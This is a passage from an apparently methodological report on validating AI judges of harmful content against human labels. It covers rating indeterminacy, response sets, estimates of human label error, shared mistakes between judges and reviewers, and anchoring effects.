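A latent class model divides the items into the two groups that best explain the pattern of labels, and the analyst decides to call one of them "harmful". If the strongest pattern comes from all the raters reacting to swearing, the hidden class will be closer to "contains swearing" than to "breaks the policy". In the earlier example, it was closer to "harmful, or a news report that quotes a threat".

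*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* calls it an important assumption that all the tests in a model measure the same underlying disease state. Harm labels can easily violate this assumption, for example if human raters flag partial compliance with a dangerous request and the AI judge flags only usable instructions. The model will still fit a single hidden class and treat the difference in definitions as errors. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* applies the method in mental health, where researchers often lack an accepted diagnostic standard. Harm labels are more like mental health diagnoses than tests for campylobacter, which is either in the sample or not.

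One way to avoid the ambiguity is to decide in advance that the hidden quantity is human opinion. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with a model called Bridge. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, z, that reflects how people rate it. The judge responds to the same score but also to features that people weigh differently, such as length or formatting. For yes-or-no verdicts, the model is

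log-odds that the judge flags = β · z + γ · X

log-odds that a person flags = z − α,

where X is a feature of the item, γ is the amount by which it shifts the judge, and α and β allow for different thresholds and scales.

To fit the model, a team first obtains the judge's probability of flagging each item, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many verdicts. The log-odds of that probability are the left side of the first equation. The team then estimates the remaining values with a logistic regression of a small set of human labels on those log-odds and the features. Suppose that α is 0, β is 1, and swearing raises the judge's log-odds by 1.5. If the judge is 50% likely to flag a post with swearing in it, the model predicts an 18% chance that a person would flag it.

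Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six AI judges on two sets of human ratings. In BigGen Bench, people score single answers, and in Chatbot Arena, they compare two. The adjusted scores matched human ratings better than the raw scores did, even without any features in the model. Bridge can also test whether a feature has a real effect on the gap between judge and human ratings, which helps a team learn what influences its judge.

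Bridge allows for random variation in human labels, but it cannot detect an error that people make consistently. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between the judge and people may come from human biases, and they adjust the judge toward human preferences because their goal is to match them. If reviewers wrongly flag news reports that quote threats and the judge correctly passes them, the judge will appear too lenient on news to a team that includes "news report" among the features. The adjustment will then raise the judge's scores for those reports until it makes the same mistake as the reviewers.

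## When a harm label has no single right answer

Adjudication, corrections for human error and latent class models all assume that every item is either harmful or harmless, even if nobody can tell which. Some items may have no correct label. Suppose a policy bans "demeaning" content but has no rule for content that users request. A user asks a chatbot for a comic insult and receives a joke about their weight. One reviewer flags the joke because it mocks someone's body, and another passes it because the user wanted to be mocked. Both reviewers understood the policy and noticed everything relevant.

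*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one label is reasonable under the instructions given. When two reviewers disagree on such a case, a second look or a specialist's knowledge would not show either of them to be wrong, as it could if one had made a slip or lacked expertise.

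*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, describes two common sources of indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out context, such as what the speaker intended, and vague if it uses a poorly defined concept, such as "demeaning". Showing reviewers the whole conversation can resolve ambiguity, but resolving vagueness requires defining the concept better.

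### Forced choices and response sets

Most labeling tasks use forced choice, which means the reviewer must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, by asking reviewers to mark every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten reviewers see the weight joke. Three think only "harmful" is reasonable, two think only "harmless" is, and five accept both. If those five have to choose one label and all give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, the count is three for "harmful" and seven for "harmless". With response sets, eight reviewers accept "harmful" and seven accept "harmless".

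Let h be the share of reviewers who accept only "harmful", b the share who accept both, and f the chance that someone who accepts both picks "harmful" when forced to choose. Then

share who choose "harmful" = h + f · b

share who accept "harmful" = h + b.

In the example, h is 0.3, b is 0.5 and f is 0, so the forced-choice share is 30% and the other share is 80%. Without slips, the forced-choice share can never exceed the other. We also can't tell from the forced-choice share how many people accept both labels, because three reviewers who accept only "harmful" and seven who accept only "harmless" would produce the same 30%.

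*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a preprint of the same study, gives a general version that includes slips:

O = F · E · θ.

Here θ lists the share of reviewers who would hold each response set after careful thought. The matrix E describes how often lapses of attention change one response set into another, F describes how reviewers pick a single label from their set, and O lists the resulting share of forced choices for each label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without lapses, O determines θ only if the task offers a separate option for every possible response set. For harm labels, adding a third option such as "both are reasonable" would be enough.

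A team can then summarize the ratings of an item in four ways, and each leads to different measures of agreement with the judge.

| Summary of the human ratings | Result for the weight joke | Measures that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common forced choice | Harmless | Raw agreement, kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Forced-choice shares | 30% harmful, 70% harmless | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, cross-entropy |
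| Every label that at least half of reviewers accept | Both labels | Coverage, the share of items on which the judge's label is an accepted one |
| Share of reviewers who accept each label | 80% harmful, 70% harmless | Mean squared error |

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error. If the judge accepts "harmful" in 60% of repeated runs and "harmless" in 90%, it is off by 0.2 on each label, so its mean squared error on this item is 0.04.

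### How two judges can swap ranks

Suppose there are 100 chatbot answers, of which 10 are clearly harmful, 60 are clearly harmless and 30 are borderline. Opinion on each borderline answer splits the same way as it did on the weight joke. Judge A passes all the borderline answers and gets 8 of the 70 clear ones wrong. Judge B flags all the borderline answers and gets 2 of the clear ones wrong. The table shows how many of each judge's verdicts count as correct under four scoring rules.

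| An answer's correct label is | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| The most common forced choice | 92 | 68 |
| Any label that at least half of reviewers accept | 92 | 98 |
| "Harmful" if at least half of reviewers accept that label | 62 | 98 |
| "Harmful" if at least 90% of reviewers accept that label | 92 | 68 |

In the usual validation (top row), Judge A scores 24 points higher than Judge B, although it makes four times as many clear mistakes. Judge B loses 30 points because it resolves borderline cases differently from the reviewers, half of whom would have accepted either label. When reviewers can mark both labels, Judge B scores higher than Judge A.

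Judge A does better again in the last row, so even with response sets, the better judge depends on the purpose. Judge B suits a platform that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call harmful, while Judge A suits one that removes only what nearly everyone could call harmful. The harm rate also depends on the rule. It is 10% if each item gets its most common forced-choice label, and 40% if an item counts as harmful when at least half of reviewers accept "harmful" as an answer.

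Guerdan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any two measures unless one always rises with the other. The proof shows only that some judges and some ratings would produce a reversal. Experiments are needed to find out how often reversals happen in practice.

### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues first simulated 50 judges and 100 items. They used each agreement measure to choose a judge, then checked how well that judge matched the human population's keep-or-remove decisions and how well it estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. When people and judges leaned the same way on borderline items, all the measures led to about equally good choices. When they leaned in opposite directions, using measures based on the most common forced choice often led to poor choices.

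The published study then tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller. Some of the tasks did not concern harm, such as rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable or whether it used a given fact.

The main weakness is that the human response sets were simulated. Existing datasets contain forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted another. The preprint shows how much this assumption matters, using five judges and Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated by people for toxicity. The next table shows how often the chosen judge made the same decision as the human population when a comment counts as toxic if at least half of raters accept that label.

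| Assumed share of "not toxic or hard to say" raters who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by most common forced choice | Judge chosen by mean squared error | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The standard method chose the best judge in the first three rows, where the recommended measure did worse, sometimes much worse. At 30%, the recommended measure did better. Mistral Small was among the worst judges at 0% and matched every human decision at 40%, which suggests that it flagged almost everything and that at 40% almost every comment counted as toxic. A team therefore needs response sets from at least some of its own reviewers to tell which measure to trust.

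In the simulations, keep-or-remove decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the full population on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. When the task offered every response set as an option, one rating per item worked as well as three on a task that did not, so adding a "both" option could reduce the number of labels needed by two-thirds.

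Slips had less effect on the ranking of judges than forced choice did, even when 30% of human response sets were wrong. But the simulated slips affected only people and were unrelated to the judges' mistakes. As an earlier section showed, a judge that repeats the reviewers' errors can outrank a more accurate one. Slips also distorted the estimated prevalence when they favored one label.

### Who labels, and what they take harm to be

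Harm labels can vary systematically with the person giving them, which carelessness alone would not explain. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) looked for such variation in posts about the 2024 US election. Thirty-four crowd workers labeled 1,000 posts for five categories, including hate speech and speculation, with three workers labeling each post. More right-leaning workers were more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation.

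The associations were small. The largest, between ideology and speculation, had a Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. For a yes-or-no label, V squared is the share of the variation in labels that the grouping accounts for. That share was about 7% for speculation and 3% for hate speech (V = 0.17). The study also had only three Republicans and one person who identified as very conservative. Each worker labeled about 88 posts, so one unusually strict person could account for much of a small group's apparent tendency. These results better support the claim that labels vary with the labeler than any claim about a particular political group.

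People may also differ because they are answering different questions. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people, recruited across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate AI-generated images from a set of 1,000. Participants rated separately how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They rated the harm to others higher, and the size of the gap varied between demographic groups. A single "harmful" label mixes the two questions, so reviewers with identical views can give different answers unless they are asked each question separately.

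The raters also left 5,372 written comments, and many gave reasons outside the set categories of bias, sexual content and violence. Some objected to distorted faces, and others to images that did not match the request. Wang, Díaz and colleagues connect some of the objections to "purity", a moral concern related to disgust. That part of the evidence is weaker because GPT-4o identified the moral concerns. When the researchers tested it on 5,000 posts labeled by trained people, it found only 20% of the posts those people had labeled as involving purity.

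### Scoring a judge without one label per item

A team can compare the judge with the whole distribution of human labels. Suppose 30% of people call the weight joke harmful. Judge C calls it harmful in 35% of repeated runs and Judge D in 5%. Both usually pass the joke, so a comparison with the majority label cannot separate them. KL divergence can. With p for the human share choosing each label and q for the judge's share, it is

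Σ p · ln(p / q),

which is 0 for a perfect match. Judge C scores 0.006 and Judge D 0.32, because Judge D almost never gives an answer that 30% of people give.

The formula is not symmetric, so swapping p and q can change which judge is selected. In the toxicity study, with no hidden acceptance of "toxic", one order selected a judge that matched 61% of human decisions and the other selected one that matched 6%. The share of runs in which a judge flags an item is also hard to interpret. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges often give inconsistent scores when they rate the same thing again. If a judge flags the joke in a third of its runs, that may reflect inconsistency rather than an estimate that a third of people would object. Asking the judge for a response set captures the range of reasonable labels more directly.

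Another option is to report the judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. An overall agreement of 80% could mean that the judge agrees with three-quarters of the raters 90% of the time and with the rest only 50% of the time. Reporting by group would show this difference, which matters if the smaller group is the target of the content. However, each group needs enough raters. If only three raters are Republicans, for example, collecting their labels on more posts doesn't make up for the small number of people. Reporting by group also doesn't settle whose view should decide the label when the groups differ.

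The policy's owner can instead settle the case with a rule, such as "Jokes about a person's body are harmful even if the user asked for them." The weight joke then has a correct label under the policy, and reviewers who pass it are making an error. A rule is usually the best choice for a common type of case, because reviewers and users can learn what to expect. Reviewers may still think the rule is wrong, but they can follow it when they label.

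A rule helps only if the judge follows it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine language models on five datasets that each defined toxic, hateful or offensive content differently. For example, "You are awful at this" might break the rules of an online game without being hate speech. The models labeled fewer items toxic under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. But improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and confident errors were the hardest to correct. Some of those errors may be faults in the datasets' own labels. Even so, a team that adds a rule should test the judge on new examples of the case.

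### Factual harms and the need for a decision

But some harms are matters of fact. If seven of ten reviewers without medical training consider the toddler's painkiller dose harmless, their votes do not make "harmless" a reasonable label. The model that Guerdan and colleagues use does not guard against this, because it recognizes only lapses as errors. It treats as genuine any response set that a reviewer would consistently endorse when working carefully, and these seven would consistently endorse theirs.

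The remedy is to choose raters who suit the question. Guerdan and colleagues allow the population of human raters to be domain experts, and a panel of clinicians would agree on the dose. For the weight joke, the relevant population might be the chatbot's users. Many items need both kinds of rater, because a clinician can say how likely a diet tip is to injure someone, but how much risk an adult may accept is partly a question of values.

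A second objection is that a platform must either keep a post or remove it, even when reviewers disagree. Guerdan and colleagues answer that the platform can collect the range of opinion first and then apply a cutoff, such as removing a post if at least half of reviewers accept "harmful" as a label. The cutoff is a policy decision, and the platform can change it without relabeling anything.

This answer again gives each item a single correct label, although the label now describes a population's opinion. Estimating that opinion from a few people introduces error. If 30% of all reviewers would choose "harmful" for the weight joke, a majority of three reviewers drawn at random would call it harmful about 22% of the time. A team that rejects the idea of a hidden truth about harm therefore still has to measure how reliable its labels are.

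### Telling disagreement from error

The most serious danger is that a team will excuse careless labels as differences of opinion. In the election study, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues found that workers recruited without strict screening often marked every category true or every category false. Those labels would have looked like wide disagreement, and a judge scored against their distribution would have scored higher by imitating people who had not read the posts. The pattern disappeared after the researchers restricted the task to workers with good records.

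Repeated labels can measure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from slips. Suppose reviewers label the same items again after several weeks, and the same person gives a different answer on a share w of them. Two different people disagree on a share d. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone, the share of pairs who hold different settled opinions is

D = (d − w) / (1 − 2w).

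If w is 8% and d is 20%, then D is 0.12/0.84, or about 14%. Roughly two-thirds of the observed disagreements would then reflect settled differences, and the rest would be slips. If people changed their own answers as often as they disagreed with one another, D would be zero, and the disagreements would not be evidence of different perspectives.

The estimate of w will be too small if reviewers remember their earlier answers and repeat their slips. Indeterminacy can also be mistaken for carelessness, because a reviewer who accepts both labels may choose one at random each time and so change their answer half the time. Collecting response sets in both rounds solves this second problem, because such a reviewer can mark both labels in each round.

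Repeated labeling cannot show whether a consistent label reflects an opinion or a mistake, such as the belief that the painkiller dose is safe. Written reasons help because they show what the label is based on.

| Cause | Second label from the same person | Typical written reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes | None, or one that contradicts the label | Correct the label |
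| Missing expertise | Stays the same | A factual mistake: "This dose is fine for a toddler" | Ask a clinician |
| Misread guideline | Stays the same | A wrong version of the policy: "Only finished guns count" | Retrain reviewers and relabel |
| Reasonable disagreement | Stays the same | A judgment about the harm: "It is demeaning even if the user asked" | Keep both labels or write a rule |

A rater's reason can also justify a label that looks like a mistake. One image in the study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues showed red paint, and a reviewer who called it violent might seem to have mistaken the paint for blood. One rater recognized the paint but objected to its likely effect on other people: "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." Whether that effect counts as harm depends on the policy.

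Reasons are limited evidence, because reviewers can invent a plausible one for a label they gave carelessly. Reviewers are less tempted to defend a mistake if they are asked for the reason during labeling, before they learn that anyone disagreed. Someone else should then check the reason against the item and the policy. Wang, Díaz and colleagues describe an earlier protocol of this kind, in which raters justified their scores in writing and arbitrators reviewed the disagreements.

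Optional comments are a poor way to find out why reviewers disagree. In the image study, raters commented on only 16.8% of the items they saw, and a third of the raters never commented. The 90 most frequent commenters each wrote more than 20 comments, and together they wrote at least a third of the total. A team that wants to understand disagreement should require a short reason for every label on a random sample of items.

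## Who is right when people and judges disagree, and whether they share mistakes

The choice between the five responses depends partly on how often human harm labels are wrong and whether people and judges tend to be wrong about the same items. If the labels are nearly always right, a team only needs to score its judge against them. If they are not, but people and judges tend to make different mistakes, the team can use known human error rates or a latent class model to recover the judge's true accuracy from ordinary labels. Both methods can fail badly when people and judges share mistakes, and the team then needs independently adjudicated labels.

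### How often human harm labels are wrong

The most direct evidence comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers labeled comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts for hostility toward immigrants. Three or six workers labeled each comment in the test set. A domain expert who could not see their labels then relabeled 120 comments, including some on which the workers had all agreed. If the expert's labels are correct, the crowd's majority vote was wrong on 14 of these comments, missing 6 of the 36 hostile ones and wrongly flagging 8 of the other 84.

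That is a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 90%. But crowd-flagged comments made up 32% of the sample, compared with 22% of the full test set. Reweighting the sample to match the full set gives a sensitivity of about 75%, with a plausible range of 60% to 90%, and a specificity of about 94%. The single reviewer in the running example has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, which may be too high for a crowd. A fifth of the crowd's flags were wrong by this measure, whereas *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* reports 2% or less for expert reviewers.

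Eleven of the 14 errors were on the 39 comments that had split the crowd. When the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96% of the time. The expert also agreed more with individual workers (a kappa of 0.65) than the workers did with one another (0.47). This could happen if the expert made fewer random mistakes than the workers, or if the expert shared a mistaken view that most of them held.

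Specialists disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental health situations agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If every response had a single correct verdict, at least one clinician in each disagreeing pair would be wrong. Clinicians would then be wrong, on average, at least half as often as pairs of them disagree, or 11.5% to 14.5% of the time. But the conversations were difficult, and OpenAI attributes some of the disagreement to differences of professional opinion.

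Some disagreements between crowds and specialists are also systematic. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) compared the safety ratings of over 100 crowd raters with those of trust-and-safety experts on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. The disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations and in the raters' reasons. Random mistakes would not produce such patterns, so adding more crowd raters would not make the majority match the experts. The researchers did not treat the experts' labels as the truth, and comparing two groups cannot by itself show which is wrong.

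*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, suggests that many disagreements involve no mistake. Its annotators reviewed their disagreements and classified the causes. At first they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be correct as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, they had interpreted the comment differently but accepted the other interpretation as valid. The only check on the labels was the annotators' own review, and people may hesitate to call a colleague's label wrong.

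Unreliable labels can hide a model's faults as well as make a good model look bad. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching, on which even experts were very unreliable. One family of models achieved "super-human" results by the standard measures. Hardy had no correct ratings to compare them with, and instead used methods that allow for unreliable labels. These showed that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both models and people had racial biases. The methods also identified tasks on which the same models could cut human costs by 80% and reduce bias. The standard scores could not show where the models were useful and where they were faulty.

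### Who wins the disputes

Several research teams have relabeled items on which an AI judge contradicted the existing label, and counted how often the judge was right. In the largest such study here, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues looked for label errors in 640 items by combining the verdicts of four language models. The items came from four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers decided every disagreement between the combined verdict and the existing label, without seeing either. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did something similar for labels on arguments, and *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) did so for judgments of whether a source supports a sentence.

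| Study | What served as truth | Disputes the AI judge won | Agreements relabeled too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Two researchers, blind to both labels | 46% | No |
| *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* | The researchers' own review | 13 of 31 (GPT-4o), 10 of 35 (o3-mini) | No |
| *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* | An independent person labeling from scratch | 51%, against 31% for the original human | No |
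| *JEV-as-a-Judge*, factuality items | A researcher, blind to both labels, with a second deciding doubtful cases | 24 of the 26 labels that both judges contradicted | 6 items |
| Hakimi and colleagues | A domain expert, blind to the crowd's labels | 14% to 33% | Yes |

If a judge and the labels were equally accurate, each would be right in half of their disagreements. By that standard, the models in the study by Nahum and colleagues were almost as accurate as the original labels, although the share of disagreements in which they were right ranged from 28% in one dataset to 62% in another. When the models' confidence was above 95%, they were right in over two-thirds of disagreements. The correct answers in this study were uncertain, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 24% of the items they relabeled.

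Qwen3.5, the only harm judge in the table, did worst. When Hakimi and colleagues compared it with the expert, it was wrong on 29 comments, while the crowd was wrong on 14. The exact share of disagreements in which Qwen was right depends on how many mistakes it shared with the crowd, but the crowd was right on 15 more comments either way. Of Qwen's 29 errors, 26 were false alarms. The expert's notes suggest that Qwen read references to immigrants into comments that contained none and mistook criticism of immigration policy for hostility.

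By contrast, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that most of GPT-6's apparent errors on factuality were faults in the labels. After the researchers corrected the labels they had checked, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.3%. This shows that when a judge is very accurate, label errors can account for most of its disagreements with the labels. The result is weak evidence about human reviewers, however, because the dataset pairs each question with a correct answer and one written to be false, and 23 of the 24 faulty labels were on "false" answers that the evidence supported.

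Three of the five studies relabeled only disagreements, so their counts of wrong labels are minimums, and rescoring a judge on the corrected labels has the bias described earlier. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also checked 20 items, across all its tasks, on which both judges matched the label. The researchers confirmed 18 of the labels, could not decide on two and overturned none. Because the sample was so small, as many as 14% of the labels that both judges matched could be wrong.

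For crowd labels on harm, this evidence favors building a better reference over treating the majority vote as the truth. The support is moderate because it depends mainly on one expert's reading of 120 comments about one topic. The support is weak for specialists' labels because the clinicians' disagreement does not show how much of it is error. Where annotators accept each other's readings, as in *ToxiREX*, it is better to drop the assumption that there is a single right label.

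A study to settle the question would sample several thousand items from live traffic, drawing from every combination of human and judge verdicts at known rates. Specialists who saw neither verdict would mark every label they considered defensible, and relabel some items weeks later. The results would give the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity for each policy on the clear items, and the share of items with no single right label.

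### How to measure shared mistakes

Agreement statistics cannot show whether people and judges share mistakes. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared GPT-4o's safety verdicts in 12 South Asian languages with those of bilingual annotators. Kappa was 0.64 between judge and human and 0.67 between humans. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but the same kappas could arise whether or not the judge and the annotators made the same mistakes.

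The direct way to test for shared mistakes is to count how often the human and the judge are both wrong on items that an independent specialist has adjudicated. If their errors are independent, the expected rate is the product of their separate error rates. This invented example uses the same error rates as the running example.

| True status | Items | Human wrong | Judge wrong | Both wrong, expected if independent | Both wrong, observed | Both wrong, maximum |
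|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 18 | 40 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 1.5 | 9 | 30 |

If the human and the judge erred independently, they would be expected to share 400 × (60/400) × (40/400) = 6 misses on harmful items. They actually share 18, which is 12 more than expected. The most they could share is 40, or 34 more than expected, so the excess is 35% of its maximum. For harmless items it is 26%. The rows for harmful and harmless items have to stay separate because both raters err more often on harmful items, so combining the rows would make their errors look related even if they were independent within each row.

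Even this moderate overlap has large effects. At a 5% harm rate, a judge that truly catches 90% of harmful items would appear to catch 68%, compared with 56% if the errors were independent. The correction based on known human error rates would give an impossible 111%.

Studies that relabel only disagreements cannot fill in the "observed" column, because they never examine the items on which the raters agree and could both be wrong. Some measures designed for comparing AI models are also unsuitable here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong, which works for multiple-choice questions. When the only options are "harmful" and "harmless", two wrong answers are always the same, so the measure is always 100%.

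AI judges may all contradict the same human label for several reasons. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items in one dataset, when far fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper notes that some items being harder than others could produce such a cluster even if the models share no flaw. Some of the 38 human labels may also be wrong. The cause doesn't change the bias in a judge's score, but it does affect the remedy. Retraining can help a judge that has copied its reviewers' mistakes, but it may do little for items that are hard for everyone.

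The 120 comments that Hakimi and colleagues had relabeled are suitable for this test, though the sample is small. If the crowd and Qwen erred independently, they should both be wrong on about three comments, and the most they could share is 11. Eight or more shared errors would be good evidence that their mistakes are related, but three or four would tell us little.

### Judges trained on human labels

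A model trained on people's labels may learn their mistakes. Nahum and colleagues scored several models against the test labels before and after experts corrected 13.1% of them, so we can estimate how often this happens. Two of the models were small ones that the researchers had fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets. If a model repeats a share s of the human mistakes, correcting the labels lowers its accuracy by (2s − 1) × 13.1 percentage points. The last two columns below are calculated from this formula and are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded.

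| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Wrong where people were wrong | Wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 76% | 73% | 61% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-v3 with extra training on inference, fine-tuned | 87% | 87% | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 74% | 83% | 16% | 17% |

The better of the two fine-tuned models was wrong on half of the items that people had mislabeled but on only 7% of the rest. GPT-4o was no more likely to be wrong on the mislabeled items than on others. This is partly because the researchers looked for mistakes only where a group of models that included GPT-4 disagreed with the label. That selection cannot explain the fine-tuned models' high error rates on the mislabeled items, since those models were not in the group. However, the mislabeled items may have been harder, and none of these labels concerned harm.

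A team that fine-tunes a judge on its reviewers' labels should therefore expect the judge to seem more accurate than it is when tested against those same reviewers. A judge that works from a written policy, as Pinterest's does, is closer to GPT-4o's position. Developers still train such models on many kinds of human preferences, so the judge could have learned some common human errors.

### Tone and other surface cues

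People and judges could also make the same mistakes because the same irrelevant feature misleads both. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 AI judges to compare the safety of an answer with that of the same answer with an apology added at the start. The right response is a tie, since an apology doesn't make the harmful text after it any safer. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with an apology almost every time. Most of the other judges preferred it too, but Command R Plus was nearly unaffected and Command R leaned clearly toward the version without one.

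The effect was smaller in a more realistic test comparing answers from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more were not reliably harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that agreement is a poor guide here because a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies if most safe answers in the test set happen to contain one. The judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

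These tests did not include people, so they don't show whether an apology would also sway a human reviewer. But people do respond to other kinds of tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI answers sounded and found that this affected how people marked errors in them, and that people preferred the more assertive answers. A confident tone could therefore lead a reviewer to mark dangerous medical advice as safe, and a judge with the same weakness would make the same mistake.

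Other cues seem to mislead judges more than people. *SARSteer* (2025) compared an AI judge with annotators on 500 responses from models that process speech and sound. The judge flagged 43 responses that people had passed and passed three that people had flagged. The researchers concluded that the judge was reacting to the topic of a response, while people saw that its content was safe. But they treated the human labels as correct, so the comparison could not have revealed a cue that misled both people and the judge.

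An individual reviewer may share a judge's weakness even when most reviewers do not. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, one of the six crowd workers flagged 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition, while the others flagged 18% to 33%. Some of the AI labelers also flagged too many comments about economic competition. If that worker had supplied the only reference labels, many of the AI labelers' false alarms could have counted as correct. A majority vote would usually have overruled the worker.

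An experiment could show whether an apology makes both reviewers and the judge pass more harmful answers, which would make it a source of shared misses. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) already has most of the design. Three annotators rated each of 500 pairs in which researchers had changed an answer's length or sentiment, to check that the edits had not made the answers worse. In the new experiment, reviewers and the judge would label the same harmful and harmless answers, with and without an apology. Each reviewer should see only one version of an answer, since the edit is obvious when the two are side by side.

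### Annotators who see the AI's label first

Experiments give firmer evidence of how seeing an AI label first affects the labels annotators choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made them more confident and moved their labels strongly toward the model's, but did not make them faster. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels when the researchers scored it against these annotations instead of those from an unaided crowd.

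The unaided crowd was the only standard of comparison, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a more objective task, checking AI-generated labels on tables of emissions data. Annotators had a weak tendency to leave the AI's errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those who liked AI less corrected more of the errors. Seeing mistakes in the AI's first three sets of labels did not make annotators more careful with the next seven.

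This effect is hard to detect in labels that people have already reviewed. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two researchers reviewed 1,874 conversations for which a second program had flagged an AI model's toxicity label as possibly wrong. They saw the model's label and explanation, and changed 169 labels (9%), 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The other 91% may have been right because the program flagged too many, or the reviewers may have deferred to the model. Having people relabel a random sample of the conversations without seeing the model's output would show which.

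### Where their mistakes differ

Judges find problems that people miss, so they don't share all of people's mistakes. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), language models and people marked faulty passages in texts, and the researchers then checked a sample of the models' marks by hand. The marks they accepted as correct overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% on a looser measure, so people had missed many genuine problems that the models caught.

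Several studies suggest that AI judges have more in common with one another than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. These figures can be misleading if the reference labels are wrong, because every judge that gets a mislabeled item right then appears to make the same mistake. The 24 faulty labels in *JEV-as-a-Judge* made two correct judges appear to share 24 errors.

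People and judges tend to find the same items difficult. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two people and two AI judges score answers to riddles. The people disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, but on only about 3% of the rest. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, but a person and a judge who are both unsure about an item are both more likely to get it wrong. Their mistakes are therefore likely to overlap somewhat more than by chance, even when the judge has never learned from the reviewers and the reviewers never see its verdicts.

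Methods that assume the judge and the human make independent errors are therefore a poor default, and the evidence favors adjudicating at least a sample of the items on which they agree. The case for both conclusions is strong when annotators saw the judge's labels, and fairly strong when the judge learned from the same reviewers. It is weak when the judge works from a written policy and reviewers label blind, because they could then share few enough errors for a correction that assumes independence to help.

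A team can check for shared false flags with fairly little work by having a specialist read items that both the judge and the reviewer flagged. In the running example, about 14 of 400 such items would be harmless if the errors were independent, and about 69 would be if the overlap in errors were a quarter of its maximum. The specialist's own mistakes would make these two cases harder to tell apart, because wrongly passing 5% of the harmful items would add about 19 to the 14. A second specialist should therefore check every flag that the first one overturns. This test does not detect harmful items that both the judge and the reviewer missed, which take much more work to find.
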